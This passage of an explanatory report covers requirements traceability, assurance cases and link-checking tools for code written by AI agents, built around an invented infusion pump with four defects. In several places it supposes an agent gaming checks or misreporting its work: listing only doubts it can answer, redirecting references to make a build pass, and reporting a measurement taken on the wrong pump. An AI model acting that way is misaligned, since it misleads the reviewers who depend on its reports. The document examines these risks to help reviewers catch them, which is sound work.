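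Researchers have long tried to automate this with programs that propose links, often by comparing the wording of a requirement with the names and comments in the code. A project manager in the car industry told Ruiz and colleagues that one such attempt had produced too many false links to be worth using. The quality of the requirements may matter too, but Hey and Frattini (2026) note that there is little evidence about the effect of badly written requirements on these programs. Matching words would also do badly on the pump, because the logging function is the obvious match for "log every refused dose", and that is the link behind D3.

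Agents can do the tedious work of entering hundreds of links, and they can write a requirement's identifier next to the code that implements it. That should make gaps in the matrix rarer. But someone still has to check whether each link is right, and reviewers have more to check when an agent produces more links.

### Whether links help developers

Accurate links seem to help people who work on unfamiliar code. Mäder and Egyed (2016), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, gave 71 people maintenance tasks on two existing programs, with links for only half of the tasks. The participants sketched their solutions on paper, so the results depended more on finding and understanding the right code than on programming skill. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

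Links should help anyone who reviews an agent's work in the same way, by taking them to the relevant code and tests. But Mäder and Egyed compared having links with having none, and wrong links could well be worse than no links. For example, a developer investigating why refused doses were missing from the pump's log would follow the link from R3 to the logging function, which works correctly. The fault is in the code that refuses the dose, which the matrix links only to R1.

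In *Preventing Defects*, Rempel and Mäder (2017) studied 24 open-source projects and found lower defect rates where the traceability links were more complete. The links may have prevented some defects by helping developers see what a change would affect. But careful teams probably also keep better links, and their care could account for part of the difference. An agent can fill in every link without taking that care, so a complete matrix from an agent is weaker evidence of good software than one from a human team.

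## How an assurance case argues from evidence to a claim

The pump's matrix records that test T11 checks requirement R2, but not why passing T11 would show that the alarm sounds within 2 seconds. An assurance case is supposed to include an argument that explains why this evidence is enough.

Safety standards often list what developers must do without explaining why doing it is sufficient. DO-178C, for example, sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, tried to reconstruct the argument behind seven of them, which cover the review of high-level requirements. Two have an obvious purpose, which is to check that the high-level requirements include everything in the system requirements and add nothing else. Rushby had to infer the purpose of the other five. One of these is that every high-level requirement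 must be verifiable, perhaps because reviewers can compare precise requirements more reliably than vague ones. A developer who wants to replace a standard activity with a newer method must show that the new method still meets the safety objectives, which is hard if nobody has written down what the old activity was for.

Some regulators now want the argument as well as the evidence. Rushby reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires a safety case (an assurance case whose claim is about safety) when a manufacturer applies to sell an infusion pump through the agency's premarket notification procedure.

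### From Toulmin to diagrams

The British nuclear industry has written safety cases since the 1950s. At first these were narratives about the design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor that relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown. They had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals. The arguments were still in long prose, and three researchers who studied industrial safety cases reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to find the argument.

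Some of the people working on this problem turned to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* (1958) describes how people argue when they can't prove their conclusions. In one of Toulmin's examples, someone concludes that Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic, because Peterson is a Swede and scarcely any Swedes are. Toulmin's model has six elements, and a full version of the argument could look like this:

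- **Claim**, the conclusion: Peterson is not a Roman Catholic.
- **Grounds**, the facts behind it: Peterson is a Swede.
- **Warrant**, the rule that leads from the grounds to the claim: scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics.
- **Backing**, the support for the warrant: figures on church membership in Sweden.
- **Qualifier**, the strength of the claim: almost certainly.
- **Rebuttal**, a circumstance in which the argument fails: Peterson's parents moved to Sweden from Italy.

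A traceability matrix records the claim (R2) and the grounds (T11), but it has no place for a warrant.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence, one of two notations for assurance cases that grew out of this work, comes from the British consultancy Adelard. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) sets out the ideas behind it. A claim states a property of the system or one of its parts. Evidence is what the argument starts from, and can be a fact, an assumption or a smaller claim with its own argument. The argument uses a rule of inference to link the evidence to the claim. It can be deterministic, such as a mathematical proof; probabilistic, such as an estimate of the failure rate from reliability tests; or qualitative, such as an appeal to the developer having followed rules that are only indirectly connected to the property.

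The other notation, the Goal Structuring Notation or GSN, began at the University of York in the early 1990s and is now the more widely used of the two, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). It presents the case as a diagram. The current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club in the UK. It has six main elements, most of which resemble parts of Toulmin's model:

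| GSN element | What it contains | Closest part of Toulmin's model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Claim |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Grounds |
| Strategy | An explanation of how smaller claims support a larger one | Warrant |
| Justification | A reason for making a claim or using a strategy | Backing |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Rebuttal, stated in reverse |
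| Context | Information that limits or explains a claim, such as the operating conditions | None |

One kind of arrow connects a goal to whatever supports it, and another connects a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, so a claim can't support itself, even indirectly. Authors use a hollow diamond to mark any claim they have not yet supported.

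Neither notation normally uses Toulmin's qualifier. Rushby objects to this omission because a reader can't tell whether the author thinks a step proves its claim or only makes it likely.

### A case for the pump's alarm

The agent could argue for R2 by dividing the 2 seconds between the code that recognizes a blockage and the code that sounds the alarm. Bishop and Bloomfield outline a similar argument for response times, in which each part of the system gets a time budget. In words, the case could look like this:

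- **Claim G1:** The pump sounds an alarm within 2 seconds of a blocked line.
  - **Context:** the delivered software, running on this pump configuration.
  - **Assumption:** the pressure sensor is working.
  - **Argument step:** add the time needed to recognize a blockage to the time needed to sound the alarm.
    - **Claim G2:** The software recognizes a blockage within 0.3 seconds of the pressure becoming high.
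      - **Evidence E1:** a review of the code, which reads the pressure every 0.1 seconds and acts on three high readings in a row.
    - **Claim G3:** The alarm sounds within 1.7 seconds of the software recognizing a blockage.
      - **Evidence E2:** T11 passed.
      - **Evidence E3:** in a measurement, the alarm sounded 1.3 seconds after the line was blocked.

The case does not yet include a reason why passing T11 establishes G3. The agent could add a justification, which would have to be something like "T11 fails if the alarm takes longer than 1.7 seconds". Anyone who opened T11 to confirm this would discover D1, because the test checks only that the alarm sounds. The fix is to add a timer to the test.

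But GSN doesn't require a justification. An author can connect a claim directly to a piece of evidence, as the outline does with G3 and T11. The SCSC standard warns against doing this too early and gives the example of a claim that a plant meets a requirement for "defence in depth", where the only evidence is "Plant design". The diagram follows the notation's rules, but a reader can't tell what about the design meets the requirement.

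An agent could also write the justification without opening the test. The justification would be false, but it would still give a reviewer something specific to check. Anyone who reads the test can see that the sentence about 1.7 seconds is wrong, whereas a bare link from R2 to T11 is hard to fault because T11 does test the alarm.

The other defects also become easier to see. The context limits G1 to this pump configuration, so a reviewer has a reason to ask where the 1.3-second measurement came from, which would lead to D2. A similar case for R3 would need to claim that the code refusing a dose also requests a log entry. The agent would have no evidence for that claim, because the code doesn't make the request, which is defect D3. D4 matches an example in the SCSC guidance on reviewing cases, which describes tests of an earlier version of a program as evidence of doubtful relevance to a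 later one.

That guidance divides a review into several steps. Reviewers first identify the argument and check its structure, for example by looking for loops and unsupported claims. They then ask whether the author has explained each step of the argument well enough to assess, and only then whether the evidence is strong enough. They also have to open the evidence to confirm that it exists and supports the claim. A program can do some of the structural checks, but the pump's case would pass those with all four defects in place, and the remaining steps need someone who understands pumps.

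Assurance cases also take time. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, cite an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. They found that language models can help review cases, but human reviewers still need to refine the results.

### Stating the doubts

An author who wants to show that the alarm is fast enough tends to look for evidence that it is. One way to counter this is to write down reasons why the case might be wrong, which are called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a report of a late alarm. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if true, doesn't support the claim. In SCSC's example, a driver travelling at 80 mph appears to be breaking the speed limit, but that conclusion no longer follows if the car is on a private road. D1 undercuts the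 pump's case in the same way. T11 did pass, but D1 is a reason to doubt that the pass supports the claim.

Eliminative argumentation, a method that Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, builds the whole case around defeaters. The author lists the reasons to doubt each claim and then tries to eliminate them, and support for the claim grows as the doubts go. The method also covers doubts about the evidence itself, known as undermining defeaters. The list for the pump could start with these:

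- The alarm may be late when the battery is low (rebutting).
- The 1.3-second measurement may come from another pump configuration (undermining).
- T11 may pass even if the alarm is late (undercutting).

An engineer who investigated the third doubt would find it correct, so the case would have to change. The engineer could remove that doubt by adding a timer to T11 and rerunning it on the delivered software. Repeating the measurement on the right pump would remove the second, and a test with a low battery could remove the first.

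Goodenough and colleagues proposed writing the result as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number that the author has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the notation reflects the idea that confidence rises with each resolved defeater, but that it does not define by how much. If two of its three defeaters were resolved, the pump's case would be written as 2|3, which does not mean that G1 has a two-thirds chance of being true.

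The score also depends on how hard the author looked for doubts. If someone points out that the alarm might be slow when the pump is handling another fault, the score drops from 2|3 to 2|4, even though the alarm is no worse and the case is more thorough. An author who lists one trivial doubt and answers it gets 1|1, so an agent could reach a perfect score by listing only doubts it can already answer. The list is more useful if some of the doubts come from other people.

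Since 2021, GSN has had its own notation for defeaters. A reviewer can draw a challenge to any element or arrow in the diagram and put a cross through the target if the challenge succeeds. The author can answer by challenging the challenge. How much a successful challenge weakens the rest of the argument is a matter of judgment. If T11 fails as evidence, for example, G3 might still hold on the basis of a new measurement, but with less support than before.

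### Assurance 2.0 and the missing premise

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) combined the search for defeaters with a stricter standard for the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby thought assurance cases had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but were working poorly for new ones, such as autonomous systems that use machine learning. An Assurance 2.0 case has a positive part, which contains the argument for the claim, and a negative part, in which the analyst looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. Any defeaters that remain go into a third part, the residual doubts, which someone must explicitly accept before the case is complete. The analyst may also build a counter-case, which is an argument that the main claim is false.

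The stricter standard is that the argument should be deductive wherever possible. In a deductive step, the claim has to be true if all the smaller claims are true. In an inductive step, the smaller claims only make it likely. Rushby had already argued for this in 2015, using the general form of an inductive step:

p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ suggest c

Here c is the claim and p₁ to pₙ are the smaller claims that support it. If the argument is any good, some missing premise a would turn it into a deductive step:

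a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ imply c

The pump's case has a gap like this. G2 covers the time from high pressure to recognition, and G3 covers the time from recognition to alarm. The two limits add up to 2 seconds, so G1 appears to follow. But the limit in R2 starts when the line is blocked, and pressure takes time to build, particularly when the pump is delivering the drug slowly. The alarm could therefore be late even if G2 and G3 are both true. The missing premise is that the pressure becomes high as soon as the line is blocked. That premise is false, and an author who had to write it down would have a good chance of noticing.

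This is a different kind of mistake from D1, because no amount of work on T11's timer would reveal it if the timer started at the moment of recognition. The matrix would not show it either, because every link would be correct.

Deductive arguments are hard to construct because an engineer can always worry about one more condition, such as a faulty sensor or an unusual tube, and nobody can be sure of having listed them all. Rushby answers that an inductive argument would not make this any easier, since the same conditions could still make the claim false. With a deductive argument, reviewers at least have a definite question to answer at each step, whether the smaller claims really imply the larger one, and they can take the steps one at a time without keeping hundreds of pages in mind.

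### Why confidence scores are disputed

Even a good case leaves some doubt, and a regulator has to decide how much is acceptable. Some researchers would like to attach a probability to each piece of evidence and calculate the probability that the top claim is true. This would let people compare cases and see where more evidence would help most.

One reason this is difficult may be that the doubt in an inductive step comes from Rushby's missing premise, *a*. An author who knows what *a* is should add it to the argument, and an author who doesn't has no basis for estimating how likely it is to be false. Rushby is more optimistic about using probabilities to weigh the evidence for a single claim, where engineers may have data on how often a kind of test misses faults.

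Confidence scores for individual claims are also hard to combine. Suppose a top claim depends on 20 smaller claims and an engineer is 95% confident in each. If the smaller claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they all depend on the same test equipment and are either all true or all false, the chance is 95%. If exactly one is always false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, the chance is zero. The scores are therefore not enough to calculate confidence in the top claim without information about how the smaller claims are related. Those claims are likely to be closely related when a single agent wrote all the code and tests.

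*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby allow subjective probabilities in the positive part of an Assurance 2.0 case but argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in the whole. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that calculating confidence is still a research topic. Analysts often give a verdict in words instead, dealing with the defeaters until none seems a significant source of doubt and then calling confidence "adequate". This verdict is less precise than a percentage, but it doesn't imply precision that the evidence can't support.

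Another approach is to argue about confidence separately. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* proposes one argument for how the developer has reduced each danger and another for why anyone should trust the first. The SCSC standard includes an example for an insulin pump. The main argument relies on the pump's design documents, which would be misleading if a patient had altered the pump. The confidence argument is that nobody has reported such alterations and that checks inside the pump would probably detect them. Rushby objects that no established method can determine how much these additions contribute, or when there are enough of them. Authors may then keep adding them as a precaution, which makes the case longer but not much stronger.

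### When the case becomes paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, because someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work at York, where GSN began, accept in *Safety Cases* (2020) that this criticism is credible. They reject other criticisms that assume developers write the case only after finishing the system. Bishop and Bloomfield warned against that practice in 1998 and recommended developing the case alongside the design, partly because adding it afterwards is slow and expensive. Assessing the software in one Canadian reactor's protection system took about 50 person-years, probably more than writing it took.

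Defeaters and counter-cases are the most direct reply to Leveson, because they make the search for problems part of the job. However, they do not remove the author's incentive to make the case succeed, and the same author may decide which doubts to list and when to consider them resolved.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, and that competent work on it could have prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and they treated the case as a matter of documentation.

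According to Rushby, British regulators moved from detailed rules to safety cases to end a "check the box" mentality and make companies take responsibility for understanding their own dangers. The Haddon-Cave review proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors.

An agent asked for an assurance case starts in a similar position to the Nimrod team. It has usually just reported that the software works, and the case is one more document to produce before the task is finished. It can write hundreds of fluent pages supporting that conclusion with little effort, and a reviewer then has to find the weak step in them.

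In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies they found in real safety arguments, including circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence. A program can detect circular reasoning that appears as a loop in a GSN diagram, but it can't recognize when two differently worded claims mean the same thing. Omitted evidence is much harder to find. According to the SCSC guidance, searching for counter-evidence is one of the most difficult parts of the work, because the search has no natural end and reviewers need extensive knowledge of the field to notice what is missing.

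### Whether assurance cases make systems safer

In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The official inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and Britain adopted them. Rushby reports that within a decade, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry had fallen by more than 75%.

Safety cases may not have caused most of that large fall. A disaster on that scale changes much else in an industry, including how managers and workers think about risk, and there was no comparable group of platforms without safety cases. These cases also dealt largely with how companies managed industrial plants, so the result may not apply to software.

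Habli and colleagues looked for better evidence about safety cases and found very little. The main review, from 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues consider the accounts of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. A fair test would compare safety cases with another use of the same money, such as following a detailed standard written for one type of product. Nobody seems to have run such a test, and few organizations would pay to develop the same system twice. This lack of evidence is common in the field because most safety activities are equally hard to evaluate.

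In an experiment on Toulmin's model, participants judged the soundness of arguments in two invented magazine articles. The findings were also inconclusive, and Rushby notes that the task was quite different from reviewing an assurance case.

Assurance cases, if they help, may do so partly because writing one makes engineers understand their system better, as Habli and colleagues suggest. An engineer who had to explain why T11 establishes G3 would probably open T11 and find D1. If an agent writes the explanation and the engineer only reads it, the document may look the same, but the engineer hasn't done that thinking. Automating the writing would then save effort but lose this benefit. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a reason to have a person write, or try to defeat, at least the most important steps of the argument.

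### Tracing a decision and justifying it

An assurance case usually has to persuade a reader. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a narrower check that a program could run each time a team releases an AI system. The paper distinguishes three properties of a system's records: provenance shows where something came from, traceability shows how things are related, and justifiability concerns whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit the release. Only a check for justifiability can block a release, because records of origins and relationships can be accurate even when the team should not have released the system.

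Azarang started from a real release process with automatic checks. The process approved a new version of an AI system based on 14 evidence records, all of which had a blank field where the tested system should have been identified. None of the checks detected this. Someone could follow the links from the decision to its evidence, but could not tell from the evidence which system it described.

A release is justifiable, in Azarang's definition, if it meets four conditions:

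- **Artifact:** the team is releasing exactly the files that it evaluated.
- **Behavior:** everything else that affects the system's behavior is also the same, including the model version, instructions, tools and settings.
- **Evidence:** the evidence came from this version and not from an earlier one.
- **Authority:** someone entitled to approve the release did so, for this version and in the right order relative to the evidence.

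The second condition exists because an AI system can change even when its code doesn't, for example when the team switches to another model. Some settings are supposed to differ between testing and live use, so the team has to declare in advance which ones must match.

Most platforms do not keep the records this would require. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software or running AI models and agents. None recorded, by default, a fingerprint of the full set of things that determine an AI system's behavior. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 instead recorded version numbers, which are weaker because someone can change what they refer to.

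Azarang also checked 15 public software projects that had adopted signed records linking their releases to the process that built them. An outsider could check releases from only seven of them on the site where the project described its process, and five of those seven had the records their configuration called for. At least seven of the other eight published only source code there, with no built files to compare.

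The survey relies on the platforms' documentation, which may differ from what the platforms do. Azarang worked alone and used Anthropic's Claude to grade the platforms, and a second grading was done without access to the first. The two gradings often disagreed about approval records, but they agreed on the behavior fingerprint for 43 of the 47 platforms, and in the second grading no platform was graded as recording it by default.

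The artifact condition would block the pump's release because of D4, since the agent changed the code after testing it. The evidence condition would block it because of D2, if the measurement's record identified the pump configuration. Neither check requires an understanding of alarms, so a program could do both.

The agent could then run all 12 tests again on the final code and repeat the measurement on the right pump. If the alarm sounded in time and an authorized person approved the release, the release would meet all four conditions. D3 would remain, and the pump would go into use without recording the doses it refused.

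## Requirement links written into agent-generated code

An agent can record each requirement link while it writes the code, instead of filling in a traceability matrix at the end of the task. This suits spec-driven development, in which a developer and an agent agree on a written specification and the agent then codes from it. The specification outlasts the chat session, so colleagues and later agents can read it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them added in 2025 or later. Two open-source tools, OpenSpec and Spec Kit, account for 89% of the files in the paper's sample.

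Spec Kit and OpenSpec connect requirements to code only loosely. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) reports that Spec Kit links the specification to a plan and the plan to a list of tasks, but the links stop when the agent starts coding. OpenSpec maps line ranges to parts of the specification in a separate file after the agent has written the code. Three other methods create the links during coding: the agent can cite a requirement on each line of code, the agent can refer to constants that a compiler checks, or a second agent can maintain the links.

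### An identifier on every line

The first method, traceSDD, starts from a specification that divides each requirement into numbered points, such as REQ-003.1.2. The agent must add a comment to every non-trivial line of code, citing the point that the line implements.

A script then looks for orphans, which are identifiers that the code cites but the specification does not contain. If K is the set of identifiers cited in the code and S is the set in the specification, the orphans are K \ S. The script flags each orphan for someone to investigate. Panda suggests making the script a gate, so that orphans would block a change, but leaves this to future work.

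The comments also let anyone search the code for REQ-003.1.2 and find every line that cites it. A comment stays with its line when someone moves the code, whereas a separate matrix needs an update.

### The citation study

Panda tested traceSDD on 70 Python programming tasks, giving 20 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 to GLM-5-turbo. Each model did its tasks under four conditions: traceSDD with citations, the same specification without citations, Spec Kit, and OpenSpec. Three separate sessions for each task and condition produced 840 implementations, all of which passed their tests.

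Panda then injected into copies of some programs code that the specification did not call for. The extras were unrequested functions, unneeded library imports and unneeded optimizations such as caching. The altered programs also passed the tests, because the extras did not break anything the tests checked. In the programs with citations, the script detected 86.4% of the extras for Claude and 88.0% for GLM. It raised no false alarms in 210 checks of unaltered programs. It detected none of the extras in the other three conditions.

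The citations made the code less consistent from one session to the next. Panda removed the comments and compared the remaining text of programs written for the same task, with 1 meaning identical:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| traceSDD without citations | 0.745 | 0.644 |
| traceSDD with citations | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| OpenSpec | 0.487 | 0.480 |
| Spec Kit | 0.460 | 0.434 |

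The drop between the first two rows is statistically significant for both models. For GLM, it was largest on easy tasks and not significant on hard or large ones. Panda attributes the drop to the placement of citations, which varies between sessions. That can't fully explain the drop, because the comparison ignored comments, so the code itself must have differed more. A model may, for example, split its code into lines differently when each line needs a citation.

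Lower consistency makes it harder for a reviewer to compare one run with another, but it is not a defect in itself, because two different programs can both be correct.

### What the detection rate measures

The injected lines cited identifiers such as REQ-099.1.1, which Panda had chosen because no specification contained them. The script looks for cited identifiers that are missing from the specification, so it was bound to find every injected line that carried its false citation. It missed some extras because their lines had no citation. On four of the Claude tasks, these uncited lines reduced the detection rate to between 20% and 67%.

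The zeros for the other conditions are just as predictable, because those programs contained no identifiers for the script to check. A script that listed the lines missing from OpenSpec's map might have found some of the same extras, but the study did not include one.

The study also provides no evidence that the script can find extras that a model adds on its own. Neither model cited a nonexistent requirement in any of the 210 unaltered programs. Panda counts this as zero false alarms, which is fair if those programs contained no extras. But the only evidence that they contained none is that they passed their tests, and the programs with injected extras also passed. If the models did add extras, that code must have cited a real requirement or none.

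An agent given the specification has little need to invent an identifier. It could cite R1 for the function that lets a nurse override the pump's dose limit, and the script would accept that. Panda recommends adding a check for lines with no citation. Together, the two checks would ensure that every line cites a real requirement, but not that it cites the right one. The study did not measure how many of the models' citations were right.

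### Constants that can break the build

A comment has no effect on the program, so a misspelled or outdated citation in one causes no error unless someone runs a script to look for it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) distinguishes instructions to an agent from mechanisms the agent cannot bypass. Telling an agent to cite every line is an instruction, which the agent can ignore. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) describes an approach that moves part of the checking to the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

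ReqToCode reads the requirements from the tool a team uses to manage them and generates a file with one constant per requirement, including its title and status. The developer or agent then refers to these constants in the code and tests. For the pump, the dose check would contain a call such as trace(R1), and each of its tests would contain verifiesRequirement(R1). The compiler rejects any reference to a constant that does not exist, so a reference to an invented requirement would stop the program from building.

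When someone deletes a requirement, the generator first marks its constant as deprecated, and the compiler warns about every line that still refers to it. After a grace period, the generator removes the constant, and the build fails until someone has dealt with each of those lines.

ReqToCode can also count the references to each requirement, which amounts to the forward check from the traceability matrix. In Schlathölter's worked example, software for a car sensor has a requirement to log invalid readings, and the count shows no reference to it in the code or the tests. Another report flags a possible mismatch if someone has edited a requirement since the last change to the code that refers to it, but the program still builds.

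The generator overwrites any manual edits to the file of constants, so an agent could not add a lasting R4 for the nurse override without write access to the original requirements.

Schlathölter acknowledges that the method guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness", and that it cannot detect code with no reference. Schlathölter also claims that code without a valid reference fails to build, but this is true only if the code contains an invalid reference. A compiler accepts a function with no reference, so a team that wants to forbid such functions needs another check.

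No experiment shows how well ReqToCode works in practice. Schlathölter reports using it to develop Ariadne, the tool that implements it. Ariadne generates constants for Java, C and C++. Python, which all of Panda's tasks use, would probably need an extra tool because it does not normally check the names of constants before a program runs.

A failing build could also make the links worse. Schlathölter expects developers to respond to a removed requirement by deleting the reference, redirecting it to another requirement or disputing the removal. An agent trying to get the build to pass could redirect the reference to any existing constant. The compiler would accept this, and the link would then be wrong without causing an error.

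### A separate agent that keeps the links

In the third method, the agent that writes the code does not record the links. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among five agents. The input is a use case, a structured description of how someone uses the system, including its starting conditions and steps. One agent rewrites the use case in consistent terms, another designs the program, a third writes the code, and a fourth writes and runs tests.

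The fifth agent, the Validator, builds a graph that connects three kinds of item:

- **Requirement elements**, such as one step of the use case.
- **Design elements**, such as a class, a method or a message between two parts of the program.
- **Code files**.

The Validator uses a language model to identify which design elements match each requirement element. It links design to code with a parser, which searches the structure of the code for a matching definition or call. It then reports any requirement element without a design and any design element without code. The design and coding agents get up to three rounds to fix these gaps, though some may remain.

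This can catch forgotten requirements. In an example from a tourism system, code written by ChatDev, an earlier multi-agent system, did not require a travel agency to log in before editing a listing. But the Validator looks for gaps only from requirements to code, so code that no requirement calls for would not count as a gap. The graph also does not include tests.

The researchers tested TraceDev on 125 use cases from two systems. When it used Gemini 2.5 Flash, its programs passed 54% of the test cases for one system and 57% for the other. Programs from ChatDev and MetaGPT, another earlier tool, passed between 13% and 25%.

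Removing individual agents gives a better idea of what the links contribute. Links can help agents keep track of what to build, but they are a poor substitute for running the code. In a trial with DeepSeek-V3.2 on one of the systems, a judge model found 55% of the expected behavior in the code from the full version and 40% without the Validator. Some of that difference may come from the extra rounds of revision rather than from the graph. Removing the testing agent instead cut the success rate from 47% to 14%, even though the Validator was still filling gaps in the links.

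A separate tracing agent can also link to things that don't exist. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, had agents design the control system of an autonomous underwater vehicle while a tracing agent recorded links. The links for the part of the design that described switching between operating modes matched an expert's list, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 73% of them led to an element that was in the design, compared with 97% for Qwen3-max and 100% for DeepSeek-V4. A program can easily find such dead links, so it is worth checking that both ends of a link exist, even though this can't show that the link is right.

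### Recovering links that nobody recorded

Most existing code has no links to requirements, and agents may leave some out even when told to include them. A language model can try to recover the missing links by reading the requirements and the code. Researchers usually report its accuracy as precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of correct links that the model finds.

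*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, November 2026) compared several methods of linking requirements to code using GPT-5, a model from August 2025. The comparison used three Java systems for which people had already listed the correct links: a tourism system, a healthcare system called iTrust and a drone controller. Only about 1% to 5% of all possible pairs of a requirement and a file are correct links.

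In the older method, retrieval, a program selects the 20 files whose text is most similar to each requirement, and the model decides which of them to link to it. The newer methods let the model read all the code at once. In the debate version, one agent argues for links, another argues against them, and a third decides.

| Method | Average precision | Average recall | iTrust: correct links | iTrust: wrong links | iTrust: missed links |
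|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 43.6% | 42.3% | 137 | 304 | 149 |
| Single agent, cautious prompt | 43.5% | 50.4% | 184 | 426 | 102 |
| Single agent, told to favor recall | 17.8% | 80.9% | 245 | 1,874 | 41 |
| Debate, told to favor recall | 24.5% | 71.0% | 227 | 1,286 | 59 |

Retrieval does badly when a requirement and its code use different words, since the right file may not be among the 20 retrieved. Reading all the code avoids this problem, but the agent that found the most correct links also proposed more than four wrong links for each correct one. Debate removed many of the wrong links but also some of the correct ones.

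Banerjee and colleagues also found that the single agent relied on file names and comments to understand the code. This caused problems in the tourism system, where some comments were mistranslated from Italian. An agent that writes code usually chooses the names and writes the comments too, so a model that recovers links from them is partly relying on that agent's description of its own work.

Linking one text to another can be easier than linking text to code. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) used older models to link requirements to documents such as designs, regulations and written test cases. On a medical system, their method linked use cases to test cases with 58% precision and 93% recall. On the other three datasets, precision ranged from 40% to 89% and recall from 80% to 84%.

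Adding "directly" to a prompt that asked one model whether a design element "fulfills" a requirement raised precision from 38% to 49% without reducing recall. But a prompt containing "directly" made a small LLaMA model reject nearly every link.

Industry documents may be harder to link than these public datasets. In *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) linked high-level requirements to more detailed ones in Japanese company documents. Their method scored 0.310 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, compared with 0.114 for an earlier method. Most of the links in the test involved images, such as diagrams, which the earlier method could not read.

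### A matrix that nobody has reviewed

Recovered links can save a reviewer a lot of work. On iTrust, the debate method reduced 29,606 possible pairs to 1,513 that a person would need to check. Alturayeif and colleagues see their method as an aid to human analysts and say it is not accurate enough to use without human oversight.

Without that review, the wrong links would make the matrix look more complete than it is. The debate method proposed between nine and ten wrong links per requirement on each of the three systems, so an unimplemented requirement would probably still have a few links, and the forward check would not report it. On iTrust, the method also proposed nearly seven links per file, so the backward check would probably miss a file that no requirement called for.

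Retrieval, a more cautious method, has the opposite problem. It missed 298 of the 393 correct links in the drone controller, so a matrix based on it could show gaps where the code exists. Reviewers would waste time on these false gaps, and someone who changed a requirement might not find all the code it affects. Hidden gaps are worse for safety because nobody has a reason to look for them.

Recovery may be more useful as a second check. A team could compare the recovered links with those the coding agent wrote and start its review where they differ. None of these studies tested that approach, and it would work less well if both models made the same mistakes.

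### The links in the pump's code

If the pump's agent had used any of these methods, D1 would pass, as it did in the matrix. For this kind of link, TraceLLM checks only whether the test case tests the use case, and the alarm test would meet that condition. D2 concerns a measurement, which none of the methods covers.

D4 would pass the citation check as long as the edited dose-limit code still cited R1. ReqToCode's comparison of dates would flag the edit because the code had changed and R1 had not, but it would also flag almost any bug fix. The comparison would not detect that the test run was out of date.

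D3, the missing call to the logging function, would also pass, because all three methods check that R3 and the function exist, and both do. With traceSDD, every line of the function could cite R3, which is a real requirement. With ReqToCode, the function and its test would both refer to the constant for R3, so the program would build and the count would show a reference in each. TraceDev's parser would find the function's definition and could accept it as the code for the logging step.

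Link recovery might help a reviewer find D3. A model that read the whole program could link R3 to the dose check as well as to the logging function, because the dose check is where refusals happen. A reviewer who followed that link would have a good chance of noticing the missing call. If nobody followed it, the matrix would contain another wrong link, which would make R3 look better supported than before.

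As with the matrix, splitting R3 in two offers the best chance of catching D3 automatically, because no code implements the half that requires a log entry for each refused dose. Panda's script would not report the missing citation, because it detects only citations without a requirement. ReqToCode's count, however, would show zero references to that half unless the agent had added a false one.

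## Checking whether the linked evidence supports the claim

The pump agent's report gives the alarm delay as 1.3 seconds, and a program could confirm that 1.3 appears in one of the agent's result files. But the agent measured that delay on a different pump configuration, which is defect D2. A number in the files supports the report only if it came from the run the report describes.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

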